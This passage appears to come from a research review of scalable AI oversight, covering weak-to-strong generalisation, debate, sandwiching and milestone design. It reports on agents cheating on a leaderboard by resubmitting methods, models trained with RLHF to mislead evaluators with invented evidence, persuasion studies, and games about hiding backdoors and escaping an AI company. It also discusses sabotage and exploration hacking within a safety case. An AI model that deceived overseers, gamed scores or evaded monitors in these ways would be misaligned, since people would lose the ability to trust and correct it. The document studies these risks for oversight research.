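Four months later, a second Anthropic study used several safeguards that the first had lacked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

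Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Every proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy behaviour from Claude or any other stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code before it ran.

The measure resembles PGR but has a different floor and ceiling:

gap closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

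Because the floor is the untrained model, a method gets no credit for what the model could already do. The ceiling is a perfect score, so a badly trained comparison model can't inflate the result. A perfect score may be impossible, though, if some of a benchmark's questions are faulty.

The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. For shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.34, while the ordinary average is 0.47. If one share is zero, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for a benchmark on which it achieved nothing.

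| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents optimized | PGR on one chat-preference test | Gap closed on three to five benchmarks per failure |
| Floor | Weak supervisor | Same model before training |
| Ceiling | Student trained on ground truth | Perfect score |
| Tests outside the agents' search | Maths and code, for two methods | A hidden benchmark and a behavioural audit for each failure |
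| Trial on larger models | No significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Gains on open models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger |

In the first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report the share of the gap closed for each failure. It ranges from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. The median is just under 60%.

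The agents optimized those scores directly, so the other checks matter more. The agents never saw the hidden benchmark or learned that it existed, and the method that led each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. For the remaining tests, the researchers picked whichever leading method had the best hidden score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden benchmark was then no longer an independent test of the chosen method. They therefore relied on Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods outperformed the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

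This is clearly better evidence than the 0.97 figure. Chen and colleagues also found that the result of optimizing a single benchmark did not generalize, which supports the advice from April to use several benchmarks.

Another finding from April, that different starting directions help agents, did not apply to the newer agents. Giving five agents different directions, this time taken from human researchers' ideas, brought no improvement. Thirty runs that each began with one human idea also did no better than 30 that began without any. The newer agents started with a shared survey of the literature, which may have made outside directions less useful.

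### Cheating, and comparisons with people

To check for cheating, Chen and colleagues ran a monitoring program on the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. They excluded 39 methods, or 2.4% of the total. In about two thirds of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 had ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

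The 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitor caught. In its summary of the follow-up, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But the same model served as researcher, code monitor and final reviewer, so these checks were not independent.

The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or improve it. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human one on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents, because their best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts.

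The agents' apparent advantage over people depends on the comparison. One of Anthropic's charts for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%. The 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human ideas. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues have since removed "reliably" from the title and changed "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving" it. The softer phrase fits their testing better, because they rejected a method only if it clearly lowered scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. Smaller losses, or losses in other skills, could have gone unnoticed.

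### Why these failures are an easier case than oversight

A person who reads a transcript can usually see that a model has given in to a user's false belief, which is why researchers could write benchmarks for the ten failures. Chen and colleagues say they chose these failures because success is measurable, unlike in scalable oversight, where it is hard to tell whether a method has worked.

The gap-closed score also leaves out the overseer. PGR includes a weak supervisor whose mistakes the student has to overcome. The gap-closed score compares a model's results on existing tests before and after training, so it can rise without anyone getting better at judging work beyond their own ability. The agents also have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

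One part of the follow-up comes closer to oversight, because a model had to improve a slightly stronger one. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

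This result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Sonnet 4, but it doesn't show that methods carry over from small models to production models. In April, researchers moved a finished method from small models to a production model, whereas here the agent optimized the production model directly. The agent also optimized the score from the Petri audit, which had been the independent check in the main experiments, and no comparable check replaced it. The supervisor wasn't weak, either, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the Opus model 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability.

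## From gradable tasks to superhuman ones

Claude Sonnet 5 was nearly as capable as the model it improved. Scalable oversight is meant for much wider gaps, on work that nobody can check. Anyone who treats today's scores as evidence about such work relies on four premises:

1. The method works on tasks that people can grade.
2. Human supervisors make the same kinds of mistakes as the weak models or non-experts in the experiments.
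3. The stronger system doesn't exploit those mistakes.
4. The method keeps working as the gap in capability grows.

If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. If any of them is false, the method might still work, but the experiments would no longer be a reason to expect it to.

The evidence on gradable tasks is fairly good for some methods. Weak-to-strong training usually produces students that beat their supervisors, and debate helps judges answer questions about a text they can't see, although leakage from pretraining may have inflated some of these scores. But even a method with a perfect record on gradable tasks needs separate evidence that it will work on superhuman ones.

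### Copying human mistakes

A student trained on a supervisor's labels could learn to give the true answer or to predict the supervisor's answer. These differ only where the supervisor is wrong, and in those cases training rewards the supervisor's answer. In current experiments, students often learn something closer to giving the true answer, probably because pretraining taught them about the subject but very little about the quirks of the small model supervising them.

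A future model that has read an enormous amount of human writing may represent "what a tired reviewer would think of this program" as clearly as "whether this program works". Human labels could then bring out the first concept instead of the second. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency.

The effect on performance gap recovered (PGR) could be large. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets wrong 5% of the questions the supervisor labeled correctly.

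| Share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student copies | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84.5% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.13 |

The supervisor is equally accurate in both rows. Only the ease of copying its mistakes has changed.

In the 2023 experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller models. Nobody had pretrained the students to imitate a weak model, whereas pretraining on human text is largely practice at imitating people. The trend could therefore weaken or reverse with human supervisors.

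In early experiments with different kinds of artificial errors, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate. The confidence loss sometimes helped even when the errors were easy to copy, so imitation of errors may be partly fixable.

In theory, plain finetuning on unlimited weak labels should teach the model to imitate its weak supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The experiments used limited data and few passes through it, so a developer who collects far more human feedback might see more imitation than the experiments found.

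One proposal from the 2023 paper would test this premise fairly directly. Researchers could have third-grade pupils, who are eight or nine years old, label training data for the strongest available models and check whether the results resemble those with small-model supervisors. If models trained on the children's labels recovered much less of the gap than models trained on labels from equally accurate small models, that would be a serious warning about using small models as stand-ins for human supervisors.

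### Feedback that rewards convincing answers

A model that copies its supervisor's mistakes is no worse than the supervisor, but it can do more damage if it learns which mistakes the supervisor fails to notice, because its outputs then look better while remaining wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer QuALITY questions with supporting arguments and another to write programs, then used reinforcement learning to push each towards outputs that people would probably approve of.

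For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The student programmers in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, not far below the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

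People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
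| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than someone tossing a coin.

The trained question-answering model picked favourable evidence, invented other evidence, and built consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, made fewer of the common errors that people look for, and passed the evaluators' tests while failing other tests.

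The time limits were strict, and more careful evaluators would have caught more errors. But these were small models, working on questions that people can answer with enough time. A system can exploit its supervisors' weak spots without being superhuman if it produces work faster than they can check it properly, as is normal with a million-line program.

The experiment also shows that an accuracy score for human judges may not hold after the model they judge is trained further. The evaluators were right 57.1% of the time before the model was trained with the task-specific reward and 41.5% of the time afterwards, so the earlier score would have overstated their accuracy on the trained model's work.

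Detection methods may have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues tested a classifier that uses a model's internal activations and that had previously detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly (ROC AUC of 99.3%). It did no better than chance on misleading outputs that had emerged from ordinary training. Tests on planted flaws may therefore reveal little about how well a detector works on flaws that nobody planted.

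### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

In weak-to-strong training, a supervisor gives the least guidance on examples where it is undecided. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a strong model's mistakes occur on these examples. It builds on work by Yang and colleagues, who studied strong models that deceive weak ones and proposed training through models of intermediate size as a remedy.

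The setup used pairs of chatbot replies labelled with human preferences. A weak Llama model trained on a third of the pairs and relabelled another third. A strong model then trained on the new labels. The remaining third was the test set. A mistake counted as "blind-spot deception" if the strong model gave the correct reply a probability below 25% while the weak model gave it between 25% and 75%.

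Across four training methods and two datasets, between 0.2% and 45.7% of the strong model's mistakes met this definition. The highest share came from training both models with reinforcement learning. On the other dataset, that combination gave 7.3%, and the highest share was 16.2%, from ordinary finetuning for the weak model and reinforcement learning for the strong one. So the danger depends on how the two models' weaknesses combine, and no method was the safest in every case.

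"Deception" is a strong word for this. The measure picks out confident errors and has no information about intent.

Osooli and colleagues suggest using the spread of the strong model's confidence scores as an early warning, because it closely tracked blind-spot deception (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings). They call the evidence exploratory. Some of the correlation probably also follows from how blind-spot deception is defined. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from about 0.12 to 0.30, and a model whose scores are rarely far from the middle will seldom assign a correct reply a confidence below 25%.

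The full measure needs human labels to establish which answers are wrong. But an overseer can find, without labels, the cases where the strong model is confident and the weak one is undecided, and could send those for closer review.

### How persuasive current systems are

Frontier models are already more persuasive than skilled people in at least one setting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again.

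AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. Many came back for another eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. In a later experiment with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

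These were opinions with no correct answer, and nobody argued the other side, so the results don't show that AI could persuade an auditor to approve a faulty program. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). That is a concern for oversight because overseers of superhuman systems will by definition know less than the system does.

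The study also suggests that limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies could be a safeguard. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Google DeepMind's word limit for debate critics worked similarly. Such limits are easy to impose, but they also reduce how much useful information an honest system can pass on.

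Together with the RLHF experiment, this makes it unsafe to assume that a strong system won't exploit its supervisors' mistakes. Ordinary training can reward doing so, and systems can already be persuasive. An oversight method needs evidence that it still works when the system has both the incentive to exploit mistakes and the ability to persuade.

### When the gap widens

PGR rose with student size on OpenAI's language tasks and fell on its chess puzzles, so widening the gap between supervisor and student does not affect PGR the same way on every task. Engels and colleagues studied how such a gap affects oversight in four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest to hide and find a backdoor in a program, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

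Each model's Elo rating for each role in each game was compared with its general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies. The important quantity is the slope, which measures how much skill in a role improves with general ability. In debate on TruthfulQA, stronger models were better judges but hardly better at persuading a judge, which favours oversight. In the backdoor game, attackers improved faster than inspectors because they produced more backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

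At a gap of 400 general Elo points, debate's estimated success rate is about 52%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The rates for the other games are far lower, but random play almost never wins those games, so the raw rates are not directly comparable.

The estimates assume a chain of steps, in which each new overseer is the model checked at the step before. If the overseen system is *D* points ahead in the game itself, the overseer's chance at one step is:

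chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives this product for a 400-point gap in two invented games, where each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

| Number of steps | Equal models have equal chances | Overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equal model |
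|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Intermediate models help only if the game favours the overseer, and even then adding more steps eventually does more harm than good. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when equally capable models are equally likely to win.

Their percentages are rough guides at best. The estimates for larger gaps extend the fitted lines without letting skill level off, although under their own theory it should. The models misbehaved because they were prompted to, not because of their training. The chain also treats each step as a separate game, but in practice an undetected flaw at one step could corrupt the overseer at the next. The method is the useful result because it produces a curve across gaps, rather than a result at one gap, that can be tested in later experiments.

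### Estimating the gain without an answer key

PGR cannot provide that check on an ungradable task, because measuring the accuracy of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model requires ground truth. The ceiling model also has to be trained on ground truth.

Researchers can still see how often the student and its supervisor disagree. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right whenever they do. Let *d* be the share of questions on which they disagree and *q* the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. Then:

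student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = *d* × (2*q* − 1)

A student and its supervisor disagree on a share *d* of questions. The student is right in a share *q* of those disagreements, and the supervisor is right in the rest. If *d* is 0.2, the student is 12 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor when *q* is 0.8 and 12 points less accurate when *q* is 0.2. Anyone can measure *d* by comparing their answers, but measuring *q* requires an answer key or a theory that can replace it.

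Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, supply such a theory for tasks where the answer is a number. Under their assumptions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

Each term is an average squared difference. The surprising part is the minus sign, which means that all of the disagreement counts as improvement.

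A made-up example shows how this can happen. A courier charges £2 per kilogram. The student can only learn a fixed rate per kilogram, and its supervisor wrongly labels two parcels £4 each. The rate that best fits those labels is £2.40.

| Parcel | True price | Supervisor's label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | £2.00 | £4.00 | £2.40 |
| 2 kg | £4.00 | £4.00 | £4.80 |

The supervisor's average squared error is (4 + 0)/2, or 2. The disagreement is (2.56 + 0.64)/2, or 1.6. The student's error is (0.16 + 0.64)/2, or 0.4, exactly the difference between the other two. The student improved because it had no way to express the supervisor's mistake. (It did get worse on the heavier parcel, so a better average can hide new errors.)

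Geometrically, the student moves to the point nearest the supervisor's labels within the set of rules it can express. If the truth is also in that set, the lines from this point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the bound follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and squared difference measures the error.
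- Any blend of two rules the student could learn is also a rule it could learn. This holds if training adjusts only the network's last linear layer.
- The true rule is among those the student could learn.
- The student finds the rule that fits the supervisor best over all possible examples.

A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions by adding error terms. These terms shrink as the student's best available rule approaches the truth and as the number of weak labels grows.

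The result depends mostly on the assumption that the student can express the truth. Suppose the courier actually charges a flat £4 for any parcel. The supervisor is now perfect, but the student still answers £2.40 and £4.80. The disagreement is still 1.6, but all of it is now the student's error. Someone without the true prices would see the same labels, answers and disagreement in both cases.

Charikar and colleagues found this reversal in simulations. When they swapped the roles of the two networks, disagreement corresponded to a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. The reversal also occurred without a swap when pretraining data was scarce, because the smaller network then learned the better representation. A larger model therefore isn't always the stronger one in the sense the theorem requires.

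Where the assumptions roughly held, the gain closely matched the disagreement. On a real dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the students' true errors were 0.04 to 0.17 above the simple bound, on values of about 1, so the extra error terms matter. The student with the lowest bound was still the best of the eight. But calculating the bound requires the supervisor's true error, which is also unknown on an ungradable task.

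For the same reason, the theory can't replace PGR. At best, disagreement gives the size of the gain. A gain of 1.6 removes 80% of the supervisor's error if that error is 2, and 10% if it is 16.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, which most PGR experiments use. The guaranteed gain there is in cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, so a student can improve without getting more answers right.

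Osooli and colleagues derive a bound for squared error that holds even if the student can't express the truth. Under this bound, more disagreement raises the worst-case error. With a supervisor error of 2 and a disagreement of 1.6, as in the courier example, the student's error could be as high as (√2 + √1.6)², or about 7.2. This doesn't conflict with the other bound of 0.4, which is lower because it relies on extra assumptions that nobody can verify on a task without answers.

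### Predicting from the models' internals

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) examines both models' internal representations as well as their answers. A representation is the long list of numbers a model turns an input into, and finetuning trains a rule that uses those numbers to produce an answer. Some directions in the space of representations carry most of the information a model gained in pretraining.

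A supervisor makes systematic mistakes where its main directions don't cover the task. The student copies those mistakes if its main directions can express them. Otherwise it tends to avoid them, even when it fits the faulty labels closely during training. Xue and colleagues therefore measure the overlap between what the supervisor's main directions miss and what the student's cover. A smaller overlap predicts that the student will perform closer to the ceiling. Calculating it requires the two models and some inputs, but no correct labels.

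They tested it on 52 language models and five language tasks, and on 150 small models that predict properties of molecules. They report that it correlates strongly with the students' actual performance. This would help a developer choose between supervisors for a task with no answer key.

The measure predicts which pairs will do better, but not how accurate any of them will be. It also mainly predicts distance from the ceiling model, which matches distance from the truth only if the ceiling is nearly perfect. A more basic problem is that it requires the supervisor's internal representation, which nobody can extract from a human reviewer, so it can rank small models as supervisors but can't predict how well people will do in their place.

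### Answers that arrive late

Once a model surpasses experts at a task, the experts can no longer write a reliable answer key for it. Researchers can still learn the answers to some questions later, such as whether a forecast comes true, a new material cracks, or a program fails in use. If overseers record their verdicts beforehand, researchers can then score them.

Suppose, for example, that a model writes hundreds of mathematics manuscripts with new results. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer program can check every step. The rest have only ordinary written proofs, which could contain errors.

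For the claims with a Lean proof, readers don't have to trust the model or follow its reasoning. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof. For the remaining claims, readers have to judge arguments from a system that may be better at mathematics than they are.

This makes such a collection well suited to testing oversight. Judges could assess the manuscripts without seeing the formal proofs, perhaps after a debate about each one, and researchers could then compare the judges' verdicts with the Lean results.

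Claims with formal proofs may not be typical, because people may well make the most mistakes on the claims that are hardest to formalize. Suppose judges assess 700 claims, 400 of which have formal proofs, and judge 90% of those 400 correctly. If nobody ever finds out whether the other 300 are true, the judges' overall accuracy could be anywhere from 51% to 94%.

A completed formal proof shows that a claim is true, but a failed attempt to formalize it doesn't show that the claim is false. Researchers would therefore learn how often judges reject correct results, but much less about how often they accept wrong ones. To measure the second rate, they would need disproofs, counterexamples or mistakes found during formalization.

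In other fields, ground truth can arrive too late to prevent harm. If overseers approve a program with a hidden backdoor, they may not get reliable evidence of their mistake until an attacker uses the backdoor.

### A record of success across widening gaps

A defender of the inference can accept all of this and still object that the standard is too strict. Nobody can prove in advance that a method will work on superhuman systems, but a long record of success across increasingly wide capability gaps should raise confidence.

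The objection is right, and a simple calculation shows how much evidence such a record can provide. Suppose researchers test one fixed method with students 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times larger than the supervisor. They initially give the method a 50% chance of working at every gap. A method that will eventually fail has, say, a 70% chance of passing each test. If the method passes all five, the probability that it works at every gap rises to 86%.

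Some existing trends support this optimism. Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes over a very wide range of sizes. In debate on TruthfulQA, more generally capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters.

However, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the 70% figure. A method that fails only once the system can produce errors no supervisor notices would pass every earlier test, so five passes would not change the odds. A record of success is therefore good evidence against problems that grow gradually with the gap, such as label noise, but poor evidence against problems that appear only when the system starts to benefit from exploiting the supervisor.

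Researchers can make the record more informative by choosing tests that a fragile method would probably fail. They could use human supervisors whose mistakes the student can easily predict, or train the strong system at length to maximize its supervisor's approval and then score it on ground truth. Burns and colleagues list a version of the second test as future work, asking whether a reward model with a high PGR holds up when reinforcement learning optimizes against it. If a fragile method had only a 30% chance of passing each test, five passes would raise the probability that the method is not fragile from 50% to more than 99%.

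## Turning a score into a milestone

A test that a fragile method would probably fail is most useful if researchers say beforehand what counts as failing. Funders in other fields have asked for this for decades. DARPA, the US defence research agency, assesses every proposed programme with the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions from George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The eighth is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

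UC Davis' *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism*, a guide for grant applicants, explains that the final exam shows whether a project succeeded and earlier checks show whether it is on course. An oversight project could use public tasks and small models for its mid-term exam, then new tasks and larger models for its final. The most important exam would test oversight on work that no person can grade, so nobody can hold it.

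### What "PGR of 0.8" leaves out

Suppose two teams each promise a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.8 by December, and both deliver. Team A gains 1.6 of a possible 2 points at classifying film reviews, a task that hardly needed a new method. Team B gains 24 of a possible 30 points at spotting security flaws, but its student still misjudges one code change in five. To make the promise informative, each team would have to settle these things before starting:

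- **Task set:** which questions, how many, and who chooses them.
- **Models:** which supervisor and student, and in studies with people, which participants.
- **Floor:** the strongest simple alternative, measured under the same conditions.
- **Ceiling:** how researchers obtain it, and how far above the floor it must be.
- **Error allowed:** the statistical margin, and how many mistakes of each kind may remain.
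- **Scorer:** someone who holds the answers and has no stake in the result.
- **Decision:** what the organization will do after a pass and after a failure.

Without a decision, a team that misses its target can carry on as before.

The three milestones below are illustrations with invented thresholds. A real organization would have to base its thresholds on what a mistake would cost.

### Illustration: a sandwiching milestone

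Sixty people who can't program review 600 new code changes with a specified AI assistant, ten changes each. Security engineers outside the project have planted a flaw in half of the changes, and only they have the answers. The floor is the assistant's own score or that of similar people with web search, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the score of a second group of engineers, and the test is void if the ceiling is less than 10 points above the floor. A mid-term trial on 100 other changes checks whether the ceiling is high enough.

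The method passes if assisted people beat the floor by at least 5 points, with a 95% interval above zero, and correct at least 40% of the assistant's mistakes. Any other valid result is a failure, and the team stops work on it. If the method passes, the team runs a trial on real code reviews, with engineers checking every verdict.

If the assistant alone sets the floor at 75%, it gives 450 correct verdicts on the changes and makes 150 mistakes. People who correct 60 of the mistakes and overturn 30 of the correct verdicts score 80% and pass. The margin of error on their 5-point gain is about 3 points if the verdicts are independent. People who correct 30 mistakes and overturn no correct verdicts also score 80%, but they fail because they leave four fifths of the mistakes uncorrected.

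### Illustration: a PGR milestone

An outside group chooses five kinds of task that the developers haven't worked on, writes 2,000 test questions for each, and withholds the answers. The developers name the supervisor and student models in advance and repeat every training run with five seeds. The floor is the supervisor's score. The ceiling is the score of the same student trained on ground truth and tuned with equal effort. If the ceiling is less than 20 points above the floor, the outside group replaces the task. The mid-term exam uses two public tasks and a smaller student.

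For the final, the developers submit their predictions once. They pass if PGR is at least 0.5 on every task and the student also beats its best score without weak labels. The threshold applies to each task because an average could hide a low score on one of them. If the developers pass, the company tries the method on a larger model's reward model. Otherwise, funding for the method ends.

With a 20-point gap, chance variation in the student's test score alone gives PGR a margin of error of about 0.1. The rule is also strict, because a method with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time. Developers would therefore need to aim for a PGR well above 0.5.

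### Illustration: a judge-accuracy milestone

Eighty mathematics students each judge ten new claims, 800 in total, after reading a debate about each one. Half of the claims are true. An outside group has settled every claim with a computer-checked proof or disproof, which the judges and debaters don't see. The debaters first train for a fixed number of steps to persuade judges of this kind. Similar groups of students judge the same claims in three other conditions: with no help, with one adviser that chooses its own answer, and with two advisers that argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's case. The best of these three scores is the floor, and the ceiling is 100%. An interim test on 100 claims, before the debaters' training, shows whether debate helps at all.

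Debate passes if judges are right at least 80% of the time, beat the floor by at least 5 points, and accept no more than 10% of the false claims. If they miss any of these targets, the company doesn't use debate verdicts as a training reward. If debate passes, the company allows one limited training run in mathematics, where it can still use proofs to catch errors.

Judges who accept 280 of the 400 true claims and 40 of the 400 false ones are right 80% of the time. Judges who accept 360 true claims and 120 false ones are also right 80% of the time, but they accept three times as many false claims as the milestone allows.

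### What organizations have set as goals

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It claimed to have "increasingly useful metrics for progress" but set no target for any of them. Its test of success, given in a footnote, is whether the evidence and arguments convince the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI did not specify how many members of that community have to agree.

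According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after it began. Both of its leaders had left, and OpenAI reassigned about 25 people. Half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The promise had a number and a deadline, but it may still have been too vague to check. One source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

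In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". Unlike the 2023 goal, this ties evidence to a decision, but "more evidence" does not define how much would be enough.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds alignment research through the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first 60 grants came from more than 800 applications. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the fund aims to learn how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try.

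UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* ties individual grants to milestones. Researchers normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, and staff check the final report against the agreed outcomes. However, the fund has no common score for comparing projects.

In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI asks for realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. It also asks for a benchmark for judging research advice, with scores that are uncorrelated with general progress in AI. Otherwise scores could rise with every new model even if oversight methods stayed the same. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, it invites researchers to measure how well newer debate protocols and weak-to-strong methods work, but it doesn't set a level those methods should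 reach.

One of Anthropic's published, dated safety goals comes close to a complete milestone. *Previous goals* records that the company decided in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks by January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. In October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal. It had compared its automated system with the best human submission for each of eight questions on three versions of its filters, and the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other.

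This goal had a deadline, a minimum standard and a test, although Anthropic did the scoring itself. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only the biological weapons filters. The goal also concerns misuse, not oversight of superhuman work.

Anthropic's alignment goal was much less definite. It had no numerical pass mark and called for systematic checks of the model's behaviour and training data against the principles Anthropic has written for it. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment.

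None of these public goals from 2025 and 2026 sets a numerical target for sandwiching gain, PGR or judge accuracy. Such a target may exist elsewhere, including in internal plans. Anthropic, for example, gives its staff and board a fuller version of its goals than it publishes.

### A safety case with the numbers left blank

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The sketch focuses mainly on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results.

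The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the second claim relies on a hypothetical process, impractical to run, in which judges rule on every possible line of argument and counterargument. The developers would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and then argue separately that those answers are mostly true.

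The fourth claim connects an error rate to a decision. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, the error rate ε is 1%, and successful sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is 10, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million.

But UK AISI warns that an advanced model might choose where its errors occur. An agent with the same 1% average could behave perfectly in two runs and take 30 bad actions in the third. A milestone based on this argument would therefore need to limit the errors in each run as well as the average. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible and use the resets to make coordination between runs harder. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets or coordinate despite them.

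Judge accuracy is relevant to the second claim. Researchers could hold trial debates on problems with known answers, such as mathematics, and measure how often human judges are wrong. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones would not. Buhl and colleagues list two unresolved problems with this evidence: results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, and it is hard to know how much systematic error is "low enough". The sketch therefore includes a way to measure judges' errors but no threshold for acceptable error.

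The first claim has a larger gap, because a model might avoid strong counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to reliably rule it out, and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

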